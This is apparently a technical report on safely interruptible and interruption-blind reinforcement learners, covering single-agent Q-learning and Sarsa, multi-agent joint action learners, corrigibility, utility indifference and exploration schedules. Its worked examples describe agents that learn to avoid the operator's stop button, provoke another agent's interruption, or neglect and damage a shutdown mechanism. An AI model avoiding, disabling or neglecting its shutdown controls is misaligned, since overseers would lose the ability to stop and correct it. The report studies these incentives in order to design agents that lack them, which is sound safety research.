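# Interruption-blind learning with several agents and in general environments

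## Interruptions and learners that ignore them

Some artificial agents that learn by trial and error are safely interruptible. An operator can repeatedly override such an agent while it learns, and it still learns the behaviour that would be best if no further overrides came. It therefore gains no reason to avoid or provoke interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the term, defined the property, and proved that some standard learning algorithms have it. Its simplest proofs concern a single agent that fills in a table of values for a small world it can see in full. Later researchers have tried to extend the property to groups of agents, to worlds with irreversible mistakes, and to agents with neural networks and memory. This section uses the broader term *interruption-blind* for any learner whose learned values or behaviour do not come to reflect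 the interruptions. Safe interruptibility is one exact version of that idea.

Operators have good reasons to want a learner that ignores interruptions, because they often intervene for causes that exist only during training. Engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth may switch it off and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds, but nobody will do that on Mars. A rover that has learned to rely on being carried back, or to avoid the engineers, has learned the wrong task.

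### Values, and a robot that stays indoors

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each step it is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and ends up in a new state. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

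The *Q-value* of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows a given policy. (These are the standard definitions, as in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024).) An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The world is a *Markov decision process* if the next state depends only on the current state and action. If such a world is small enough, the learner can keep its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action.

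Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. The designers chose the right rewards and nobody has altered them, but the interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes.

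The bias can also favor shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, explains that if shutdown means a total return of zero, an agent that expects a positive return can do better by interfering with the button to prevent shutdown, while one that expects a negative return can do better by causing it.

Throwing away every training episode in which a human stepped in can make the bias from interruptions worse. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small example. In the starting state, action b is worth γ/2 and action a only γ/3, so b is the right choice. Action a leads to a state from which the agent goes on to either a poor state or a good one, and the operator interrupts whenever it enters the poor one. Deleting the interrupted episodes leaves only the good outcomes in the record. The estimated value of a doubles to 2γ/3, so the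 learner switches to a and is interrupted more often than before. The bias persists even if the operator lets a small constant share of the poor outcomes through.

### The override as part of the agent

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward to cancel the bias from a single interruption. The 2016 scheme instead temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action, leaving its observations and rewards unchanged.

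The scheme has three parts. The *initiation function* I looks at the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption is called for. It might respond to a signal from the operator's remote control, or to a sensor that recognises the edge of a cliff. In the simplest version, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as their example, I is 1 while a STOP button is down and 0 while it is up. The *interruption policy* πᴵᴺᵀ is what the agent does during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or halting all motion. The *interruption probability* θ is the chance that the agent obeys once an interruption has been called. The policy that it follows otherwise, π, is its *base policy*. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

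θ·I(h)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a given h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a given h).

θ starts below 1, so the agent can sometimes disobey the operator. This lets it learn what its own actions lead to, including in states where the operator tends to step in. If the override always took hold there, the agent would never try anything else in those states and might never find the best policy. θ also has to rise to 1 over time, because the operator wants a button that works, and how fast it may rise depends on how much the agent explores. As long as learning requires θ to stay below 1, the button is not a dependable emergency stop, and it is least dependable early in training, when the agent is least competent.

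The scheme's central idea is to put the override in the robot's choice of actions. In the original warehouse story, the shutdown was an event in the world. When the robot went outside, half the time it found itself back indoors with nothing. Under the scheme, the world stays as it was, and carrying a box still earns 1 whenever the robot does it. When it rains, the robot's own controls select "go back inside" for a while, as if it had decided to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore count I and θ as parts of the agent, not of the environment. θ is the probability that a button press takes effect, not the probability that somebody presses the button.

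They call a base policy safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the base policy become optimal for a future without interruptions. "Becomes optimal" needs a more careful definition in worlds where a mistake can be permanent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, said less formally that the agent should act as though there will be no more interruptions, however many it has been through.

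Making a learner ignore interruptions is difficult because the agent keeps learning while the operator interrupts it. Interruptions damage this learning because they can cut exploration short and they change the history the agent learns from. The problem would be easy if training ended before the first interruption, since one could train the agent to the optimum, stop the learning, and then add the interruption mechanism.

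### A world in which avoidance pays

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that maximising reward and ignoring interruptions can be incompatible. Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount of 0.5. The agent starts in s₁, where it can take action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it in s₁, or action a, which earns 1 and takes it to s₂. In s₂, action a earns 1 again. But the operator interrupts the agent in s₂, forcing it to take action b, which earns 0 there.

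Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in s₁ and always taking b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

Now let θ be at least 0.5. An agent that heads for s₂ earns 1 immediately. On the next step it earns 1 only if the interruption fails to take hold, which has probability 1 − θ. Suppose, generously, that it earns 1 at every step after that. Its total is then at most

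1 + 0.5·(1 − θ) + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5),

which is 1.75 when θ is 0.5, and falls towards 1.5 as θ approaches 1. Staying in s₁ is still worth 1.8, because nobody interrupts the agent there.

So an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive stays in s₁. It has learned to avoid the place where people stop it, without making an error or tampering with anything. In a future without interruptions, its policy would be worth 1.8, while the best available policy would be worth 2. Because the agent never goes back to s₂, this gap of 0.2 never closes, and the agent fails the definition of safe interruptibility. To meet it, the learner must enter s₂ every time, lose reward to the operator, and learn nothing from the loss. Whether an algorithm does this depends on one term in its update rule.

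### Three update rules

Each of the three learners below keeps a table of Q-values and usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes explores at random. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) a little way towards r plus the discounted value of s′. The *learning rate* α sets how far it moves. The learners differ only in which action they use to value s′.

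| Learner | New value of Q(s, a) | The action a′ | Interruption-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)] | The action with the highest entry in s′ | Yes |
| Sarsa | (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)] | The action the agent really takes next | No |
| Safe Sarsa | (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)] | An action drawn from the base policy, whether or not the agent carries it out | Yes |

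Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is *off-policy*. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it, Q-learning backs up values for the best policy, whatever policy the agent follows. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Q-learning can therefore use experience from any source, such as older versions of the policy or logs from a different system. The history of an interrupted agent can be seen as another such source, collected under a different policy.

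In the two-state world, when the agent has gone from s₁ to s₂ and the interruption forces b, Sarsa updates its estimate of a in s₁ using the forced action. The low entry for b in s₂ therefore lowers that estimate. Over many visits, Sarsa comes to value s₂ at θ times the entry for the forced action plus 1 − θ times the best entry, where θ is the interruption probability. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa's values converge to this biased mixture, and that Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible.

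Q-learning uses the best entry for s₂, which belongs to action a, even when the agent was not free to take that action. Its entries for s₁ settle at 1 + 0.5·2 = 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5·2 = 1.9 for action b, so it keeps choosing a however often the operator steps in. It does learn that b earns nothing in s₂, but that would be true without an operator. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the general reason. Q-learning's update uses only the state, action, reward and next state from the agent's experience, and once the state and action are fixed, neither the reward nor the next state depends on θ.

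Orseau and Armstrong introduce Safe Sarsa, which repairs Sarsa with a small change. After arriving in s₂, it draws an action from its own base policy and uses that action's value in the update, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else. Its values then converge to the same table whatever θ is, and as random exploration fades, that table becomes the one Q-learning finds.

The proofs hold only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, its random exploration dies away in the long run, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The guarantee covers only the values the agent eventually reaches, so an interrupted Q-learner can be badly wrong for a long time before then. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every kind of algorithm can be made safe so easily, and they name policy search, which adjusts the policy directly,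 as a doubtful case.

The set-up also assumes that an interruption replaces the agent's action, and Q-learning ignores only interruptions of this kind. If shutdown instead freezes the agent in place, or if the rain and the human carrying the robot indoors are events in the world, as in the first version of the warehouse story, Q-learning will learn about the interruption and avoid it like any other bad outcome. *AI Safety Gridworlds* accordingly ties the safety of off-policy methods to overriding the action. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, states the restriction more broadly, saying that the approach needs a description of the world that includes neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. This is easy to arrange for a robot in a simulator, but I and θ would be hard to keep out of the world an agent learns about if it can observe its own hardware and the people who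 supervise it.

### Having a stop button and learning nothing from it

In AI governance, by contrast, "interruptibility" now usually means that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Developers meet this demand through engineering, for example with shutdown controls that run outside the agent's own reasoning, in the operating system or the surrounding infrastructure. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) adds the legal questions of who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence is enough to justify stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

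Newspapers confused the two ideas from the start, describing the 2016 paper as Google's "big red button". El Mhamdi and colleagues objected that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. They are right about the paper's purpose, but their remark about kill switches has held up less well. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. In incidents where stopping an agentic system would have been possible but did not happen, the technical capacity to stop was mostly what was missing.

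An operator can have a reliable stop mechanism without a learner that ignores interruptions, and vice versa. The reward-maximising agent in the two-state world would stay in s₁, where the operator never interrupts it, even with a perfect, tamper-proof stop mechanism. A Q-learner would be blind to overrides even if the button failed half the time. Someone who wants to correct an agent during training needs both properties. If the button works but the agent learns to avoid places where it gets interrupted, the operator will gradually stop using the button in the situations it was built for.

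Blindness also falls well short of *corrigibility*, the wider goal of an agent that cooperates with correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask for an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it builds new systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates these demands from two narrower ones due to Elliott Thornley, that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and that it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme is aimed at roughly the narrower pair. The override makes the agent obey once θ is near 1, and the learning rule removes the incentive to avoid or seek the override, but nothing in the scheme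 gives the agent a motive to keep the button working.

Soares and colleagues had already shown how this goes wrong in a related design called *utility indifference*, which adds a correcting term to the agent's goal so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. They prove that, until it sees whether the button has been pressed, such an agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. The agent will therefore not give up any utility, however little, to keep shutdown working. In their example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to a shutdown command takes even slightly more effort, the agent leaves the feature out.

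Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, class interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make a series of decisions, and they note that indifferent agents may have no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved their result for a utility maximiser in a three-step model, so it does not apply directly to a tabular Q-learner, but the underlying reason does. A learner that estimates values for a future without interruptions assigns no value to a working button. If oiling the button's hinge reduces the warehouse robot's reward by 0.01, the robot will not oil it. If the shortest route to a box runs over the button's cable, the robot will drive over the cable without aiming to disable anything.

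### What the single-agent proofs take for granted

Even this limited property depends on the agent being the only learner in its environment. Its reward and next state then depend on its own action and on nothing that an override could change without the agent observing it. When there is a second learner, interrupting one changes what the other experiences. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that the Markov assumption fails once agents adapt to each other, because the current state no longer determines what comes next.

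The table is finite and has a separate entry for each state and action. Interruptions that push the agent towards certain states make it update some entries more often than others, but the extra updates do not overwrite the rest, as they could in a neural network that uses the same parameters for many states. The agent also sees the whole state at every step, so it needs no memory, where an override could leave traces. It can get from any state to any other in finite time, so no mistake by the agent or the interruption policy is permanent, and the agent can return to the states where the operator stopped it as often as needed to learn what would have happened without the interruption.

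## Two self-driving cars: a definition for learners that see each other's actions

When two learners share a road, one can learn from an override of the other. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on an endless, narrow road. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle in front. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot overtake. Without overrides, both cars learn to drive as fast as they can with a large gap between them.

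Now Adam often takes over and brakes for safety, while Bob never intervenes. But Adam does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. His braking slows both cars, so Bob's car can gain by tailgating. Suppose the reward is 1 for a step at full speed and 0 for a step slowed by Adam, and tailgating reduces the reward by 0.1 per step. If Adam brakes on one step in five whenever the gap is large, Bob's car averages 0.8 per step by keeping the gap and 0.9 by tailgating. Without Adam's braking, it would average 1 by keeping the gap.

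Adam's brakes still work, and he is formally in full control of his car. But when it snows and he wants to slow down before a bend, he cannot, because Bob's car is too close. Interruptions are meant for situations like this one, which the designers left out of their model, but here they fail.

In the notation of the override scheme, the initiation function I is always 0 for Bob's car. For Adam's car, it is 1 when the car is going fast and Bob is not too close. Replacing an agent's action hides the interruption only from that agent. To Bob's car, Adam's braking is an event in the world, like the rain in the first version of the warehouse story. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that giving each car its own safely interruptible single-agent algorithm would not help.

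An agent may also learn to provoke another's interruption. In a variant from the post *indifference multiple changes multiple agents*, two cars train on a cold track for a race on a tropical one. When a car skids on ice, a controller brakes it remotely and compensates its reward, so that the car does not learn to avoid ice. Suppose the second car has a 40% chance of winning, but is certain to win if it forces its rival onto the ice. Forcing the rival off then raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 1, and compensating the rival does not remove that incentive. The post proposes correcting both rewards at once, by +0.6 for the braked car and −0.6 for the other, so that neither gains or loses. A reader objected in the discussion that these corrections require the designer to know a lot about every agent, and that a new agent could disrupt the balance between them.

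Adam might also be malicious and brake to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the term *Byzantine* from distributed computing for an operator whose behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. They treat a malicious Adam and a cautious one as the same problem, because an agent that learns nothing from the pattern of interruptions is safe from both.

### Why optimality no longer works as the yardstick

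The standard model for several learners is the *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process from one agent to m. It consists of a set of states S, a transition function T, and a set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function rᵢ for each agent i. At every step, all agents see the state s of the whole system and choose their actions at the same time. The combination a = (a₁, …, aₘ) is the *joint action*. Each agent's reward and the next state s′ depend on s and all of a. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) describes the general version, in which T gives probabilities for the next state.

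Orseau and Armstrong's definition is based on optimal policies, but in a Markov game, an agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of all the other agents. The best speed for Bob's car, for example, depends on how Adam's car drives, which is still changing as Adam's car learns.

One could instead require the group to reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. But learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to reach one, even in simple games. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) attributes the difficulty to each agent's environment changing as the others learn. Shoham and colleagues found only narrow guarantees in the literature up to 2003. Minimax-Q converges in every *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash-Q converges in two special classes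 of games, but only if the agents' tables stay within the class throughout learning, which is hard to check in advance. Shoham and colleagues also doubted that equilibrium was the right goal, since a game may have several equilibria and the concept does not specify how an agent should play before reaching one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the requirement on where learning ends up. Their definition instead requires that interruptions not change any individual step of learning.

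### The two conditions

Each agent has its own initiation function, interruption policy and θ, so an operator can interrupt one agent without interrupting the others. Qᵢ is agent i's table before a step, and Qᵢ′ is its table after the step. A group has *dynamic safe interruptibility* if two conditions hold for all initiation functions and interruption policies.

1. Some sequence of θ rises to 1 while, for every state s, every joint action a and every time t, the group takes a in s at some step after t.
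2. For every agent i, every step, every state s, every action a and every possible table q,

P(Qᵢ′ = q | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a, θ) = P(Qᵢ′ = q | Q₁, …, Qₘ, s, a).

The first condition is infinite exploration, which means that every combination of actions must keep occurring in every state, even as the agents come to obey almost every interruption. As with a single agent, this limits how fast θ can rise.

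Under the second condition, the next table does not depend on θ, given all the current tables, the state and the action. No interruption takes effect when θ is 0, so each update has the same distribution, given the same information, as in an uninterrupted group. Interruptions therefore cannot create new *fixed points*, which are tables that the update rule leaves unchanged on average. Here a is the kind of action for which the agent's table has entries. A *joint action learner* has an entry for every combination of the agents' actions. An *independent learner* has entries only for its own actions, which makes the second condition much harder to meet.

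The two-state world from the previous section shows how an update can break the second condition. Suppose Sarsa has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts from the correct values for a future without interruptions, which are 2 for action a in s₁, 2 for a in s₂ and 1 for b in s₂. The agent takes a in s₁, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s₂. If it is free to take a again, the new entry for a in s₁ is 0.9·2 + 0.1·(1 + 0.5·2) = 2. If the operator forces b, the new entry is 0.9·2 + 0.1·(1 + 0.5·1) = 1.95. Ignoring exploration, the table therefore changes with probability θ. Q-learning would leave the entry at 2 in both cases.

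A *neutral learning rule* prevents this kind of leak. Let F be the function that computes the new table from the current table and the latest experience. The rule is neutral if F does not use θ and the experience is independent of θ given the state, the joint action and the current tables. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but Sarsa is not, because its experience includes the next action, which an interruption may have determined.

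### The proof for joint action learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a neutral rule have dynamic safe interruptibility, provided they explore enough. They assume that at the end of each step every agent knows exactly what all the agents did, including any actions that operators forced.

The exploration requirement supplies the first condition directly. For the second, take one agent and the single entry it updates, the one for state s and joint action a. The probability that this entry becomes q is a sum over all possible rewards r and next states s′:

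P(Qᵢ′(s, a) = q | Q, s, a, θ) = Σ P(F(s, a, r, s′, Q) = q | Q, s, a, r, s′, θ) · P(r, s′ | Q, s, a, θ),

where Q stands for all the agents' current tables. θ appears in both factors on the right. It drops out of the first because the rule is neutral, so F makes no use of it. It drops out of the second because an interruption can affect the world only by changing what some agent does, and a already records what every agent did. Once the joint action is fixed, it makes no difference to the reward or the next state whether Adam's foot or his car's software applied the brakes. Neither factor depends on θ, so the sum does not either. All the other entries stay as they were, and the result therefore holds for the whole table.

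Bob's car now has separate entries for "Adam's car drives on, mine keeps the gap" and "Adam's car brakes, mine keeps the gap". When Adam brakes, the poor reward affects only the second entry. If Bob's car looks for the highest entry in its table, it finds "drives on, keeps the gap" and has no reason to tailgate.

The separate entries make each agent's table very large. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, so each table needs nearly ten million entries for every state. The agents also have to know each other's actions. A reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper pointed out that cars of different brands might exchange no information. In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the cars would need some global norms of communication, and add that the property may be impossible to achieve for agents that do not communicate.

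The same proof covers a single agent with a neutral rule. El Mhamdi and colleagues infer that a group of joint action learners has the property if each agent has it. Related properties do not carry over to groups so easily. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that are unsure whether a human would want their action, and that can act, wait for approval or switch themselves off. It calls an agent individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, waiting is at least as good for it as its other options. Two such agents are also corrigible as a pair if the utility of acting together is the sum of the utilities of acting separately. In several cases where the utilities do not add up this way, the pair can reach an equilibrium in which at least one agent prefers not to wait. Agrawal and colleagues study what agents choose given what they expect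 of each other, whereas the theorem of El Mhamdi and colleagues covers only what agents write in their tables. Choosing an action from a table of joint values raises further problems.

### From the table to an action

Even with choices left aside, interruptions can influence which of several equilibria a group reaches, because the second condition governs what an update does but not how often each update happens. In a game from Claus and Boutilier, two agents have two actions each, and both earn 10 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Independent learners settled on each equilibrium in about half of the trials. Suppose instead that two joint action learners start with every table entry at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and an operator forces both to take the second action ten times. Their entry for that pair of actions rises to about 6.5 while the others stay at 0, so they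 keep choosing the second action after the operator leaves. Every update was the same as it would have been without an operator. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their definition permits it. It doesn't reduce the agents' reward in this game, because both equilibria give 10.

The bias is more costly when an agent predicts what the others will do. A joint action learner has no single value for its own action, because that value depends on what the other agents choose. Claus and Boutilier's learner handles this by counting. It treats the share of past rounds in which the other agent played b as the probability P(b) that it will play b next, and values its own action a at

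EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b)·P(b),

summed over the other agent's actions b.

These counts include forced actions. In another of their games, simplified here by leaving out the penalty that most versions include, two agents have three actions each. Both earn 10 if they both choose the first or both choose the third, 2 if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first agent's table is exactly right, and the operator has forced the second agent to take its second action in eight of ten rounds. In the other two rounds, the second agent tried its first and third actions once each. The first agent then values its own second action at 0.8·2 = 1.6 and its first and third at 0.1·10 = 1 each, so it chooses the second. If the second agent had played all three actions equally often, the first agent would have valued its second action at 0.67 and the others at 3.33 each.

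If the first agent keeps choosing its second action, its partner's counts shift toward that action, and soon the second action is the best reply for both. The pair can then keep earning 2 instead of 10 long after the operator has left because, as Claus and Boutilier note, agents at an equilibrium keep confirming each other's predictions. The tables satisfy the second condition throughout, and θ affects behaviour only through the counts, so the theorem covers the original joint action learner's table but not its behaviour.

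Shoham and colleagues also give a version for games with many states, in which the update rule itself uses the predictions. In that version, the values in the table would also depend on θ. Bob's car would count how often Adam brakes when the gap is large, use that frequency to value the large gap, and learn to tailgate after all.

In response, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose extending the second condition to every quantity the policy uses, including any model of the other agents. This would rule out the counts. An agent might try to count only the actions that its partner chose freely, but it cannot tell from seeing an action whether someone forced it.

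Alternatively, the agents can choose actions without predicting each other. If they cooperate and the game has only one equilibrium, each can play its part in the joint action with the highest value. If several joint actions are equally good, they also need some way to agree on one. For agents whose interests conflict, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest two neutral rules. Minimax-Q values a state by the best average reward the agent can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does:

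V(s) = max over p of min over b of Σ p(a)·Q(s, a, b),

where p is a random choice among the agent's own actions a, and b is the opponent's action. Nash-Q treats the agents' tables as the payoffs of a one-step game, and values the state at what the agent would earn in a Nash equilibrium of that game.

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that Nash-Q and minimax-Q both require each agent to know the others' tables. According to the formulas in Shoham and colleagues' survey, Nash-Q does require this, but minimax-Q needs only the agent's own table. Nash-Q also needs a way to select an equilibrium when there are several. In the published paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues favour minimax for choosing actions because the other agents' actual actions don't affect it.

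Minimax would work well for Bob's car. If the car is close behind Adam's, the worst thing Adam can do is brake, so a car that prepares for the worst keeps its distance however rarely Adam brakes. But Shoham and colleagues see little justification for the rule outside zero-sum games, and in cooperative games it can greatly reduce the agents' rewards. In the three-action game, an agent that guards against the worst case chooses its second action with probability 5/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. Two such agents average 10/7 per round, or about 1.4, when they could get 10.

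### How the two definitions relate

A reviewer for the 2017 NIPS conference asked El Mhamdi and colleagues whether their definition implies Orseau and Armstrong's, or the other way round. Neither definition implies the other. Two counterexamples show this, using a single agent so that both definitions apply. The counterexamples are original to this report.

The first is a learner whose update rule always returns the old table. The new table therefore cannot depend on θ, so the second condition holds. If the agent also explores enough, the first condition holds too. Suppose this agent is in a world with one state and two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and its starting table favours the worse action. It tries the better action from time to time but never records the result. As its exploration fades, the value of its base policy falls towards 0, while the best policy is worth 2 with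 a discount of 0.5. The agent has dynamic safe interruptibility but is not safely interruptible in the original sense.

The second counterexample is a learner that changes gradually from Sarsa to Q-learning. At step t it uses Sarsa's update with probability 1/t and Q-learning's otherwise. In the two-state world, with the values and learning rate used above, the entry for a in s₁ drops to 1.95 with probability θ/t. This probability depends on θ at every step, so the learner never meets the second condition, but the dependence fades as t grows. Orseau and Armstrong rely on a standard convergence lemma that allows a disturbance in the updates if it shrinks to zero. The occasional Sarsa update qualifies because the values are bounded and its probability tends to zero. With enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the table therefore converges to the same values as under Q-learning, and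 the base policy becomes optimal. This learner is safely interruptible in the original sense, which allows interruptions to bias the agent if the bias vanishes over time.

The never-learning agent meets every requirement except convergence to the best policy. A neutral rule meets both definitions if it converges to the optimal table whenever the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and if the base policy then comes to follow that table. Single-agent Q-learning does this under the usual conditions.

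El Mhamdi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition needs no proof of convergence, because this makes it easier to apply to learners that replace the table with a neural network. Even with evidence that such a learner's updates ignore θ, we would still need separate evidence that it learns the task.

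## How much an interrupted group must explore

The guarantees for single-agent Q-learning and for joint action learners both depend on infinite exploration, however often the operator interrupts the agents. Orseau and Armstrong, and later El Mhamdi and colleagues, study this for *ε-greedy* agents. With probability ε, such an agent picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry in its table.

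Exploration is hardest when the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Suppose the interruption policy always picks the same action, such as braking. An agent then does something else only if it ignores the interruption, which happens with probability 1 − θ. To try an action that doesn't have the highest value in its table, it must also explore, which happens with probability ε.

### Why exploration must fade but never end

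*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) introduced the usual requirement, *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*. The agent must try each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices must converge to the actions with the highest values in its table. The second condition requires ε to fall to 0, because an agent with a fixed ε of 0.1 would still act at random a tenth of the time after it had learned everything.

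Constant exploration can also change what an agent learns. In one state of a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, an agent that never explores should choose action r, which is worth 75.8, over action l, which is worth 74.9. An agent that explores half the time does slightly better with l, at 58.8 against 58.6, because it may randomly take a bad action after r. Safe Sarsa estimates the next state's value using an action drawn from its base policy, which includes random actions, so with ε fixed at 0.5 it would learn to prefer l.

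ε must shrink to 0, and θ must rise to 1 for the button to become reliable, but both must change slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

### Adding up small chances

The *Borel–Cantelli lemma* makes "slowly enough" precise. Suppose an event has probability p₁ at the first opportunity, p₂ at the second, and so on. The sum p₁ + p₂ + … is the expected number of times it happens. If the sum is finite, it almost surely happens only finitely often. If the sum is infinite and the opportunities are independent, the event almost surely happens infinitely often.

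An agent's choices are not independent, because each one can change the table and therefore the next choice. Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma, in which each pₙ is the probability given everything that happened before. Both directions of the lemma still hold.

The probabilities may therefore shrink to 0 if they shrink slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms together are more than 1/2, and so on. But the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 1.65.

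For one agent, Orseau and Armstrong set ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n at the n-th visit to a state, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. If |A| is the number of actions, the agent takes any given action with probability at least

(1/|A|)·(c/√n)·(c′/√n) = cc′/(|A|·n).

This is a constant times 1/n, so the sum is infinite, and the agent tries the action infinitely often if it visits the state infinitely often.

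Singh and colleagues show that the agent visits every state infinitely often. There are finitely many states, so the agent must visit some of them infinitely often. If these were not all the states, some action in one of them would have a positive chance of leading to a state outside this set, because the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it would also leave the set infinitely often. This is a contradiction, because the agent visits each of the finitely many states outside the set only finitely often.

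Orseau and Armstrong's other schedule is ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t counts all steps since the start. Because ε keeps falling while the agent is away from a state, the proof must show that the agent returns often enough. Suppose the right actions take the agent from any state to any other in at most M steps on average. The agent then arrives within 2M steps at least half the time. The chance that it takes all the right actions by luck and then tries the action in question, ignoring the button throughout, is at least a constant divided by (log t)^(4M+2). Any fixed power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the sum is again infinite.

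### The rate for several agents

In a group of m agents, each agent draws separately whether to obey and whether to explore. Consider a joint action in which no agent's part is its greedy choice or the one its interruption policy picks. The group tries it only if all m agents ignore the button and explore on the same step, and each then picks the right action. With |A| now the number of joint actions, this has probability

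εᵐ·(1 − θ)ᵐ/|A|.

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the square roots with m-th roots, setting ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m). The appendix of their preprint gives a probability of order 1/n. But substituting these rates into the product gives

(c/n^(1/m))ᵐ·(c′/n^(1/m))ᵐ = (cc′)ᵐ/n².

Exploration contributes one factor of 1/n to the probability, and the ignored button contributes another. The sum of 1/n² is finite, so if such a joint action stays non-greedy, the group tries it only finitely often. This check and the calculations that follow from it are original to this report. When m = 1, the formula should give Orseau and Armstrong's square roots, but it gives ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n, which confirms the problem.

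A small game shows how agents that explore at the published rates can miss the best reward. Two joint action learners have three actions each and care only about the immediate reward. Each earns 10 if both choose the third action, 2 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Their tables start with the correct value of 2 for choosing the second action together and 0 everywhere else, and the operator keeps trying to force the first action on both. At the published rates with c = c′ = 1, the probability that they try the third action together at step n is 1/(9n²). The probability that they never do, and therefore never discover the reward of 10, is about 83%.

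The schedule works for m agents if it uses 2m-th roots. With ε = c/n^(1/(2m)) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/(2m)), the product is (cc′)ᵐ/n, whose sum is infinite. Setting m = 1 gives back the square roots. The logarithmic schedule works unchanged, because having m agents only raises the power of log t in the proof from 4M + 2 to m(4M + 2), and t still grows faster. The designer can therefore use it without knowing how many agents there will be.

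The error affects only the first schedule's θ. The theorem still holds, because ε = c/n^(1/m) is compatible with some θ that rises to 1. For example, θ = 1 − c′/(log n)^(1/m) gives a product of (cc′)ᵐ/(n·log n), whose sum is infinite, though it grows extremely slowly. The theorem on joint action learners also holds, because it only needs some such θ to exist.

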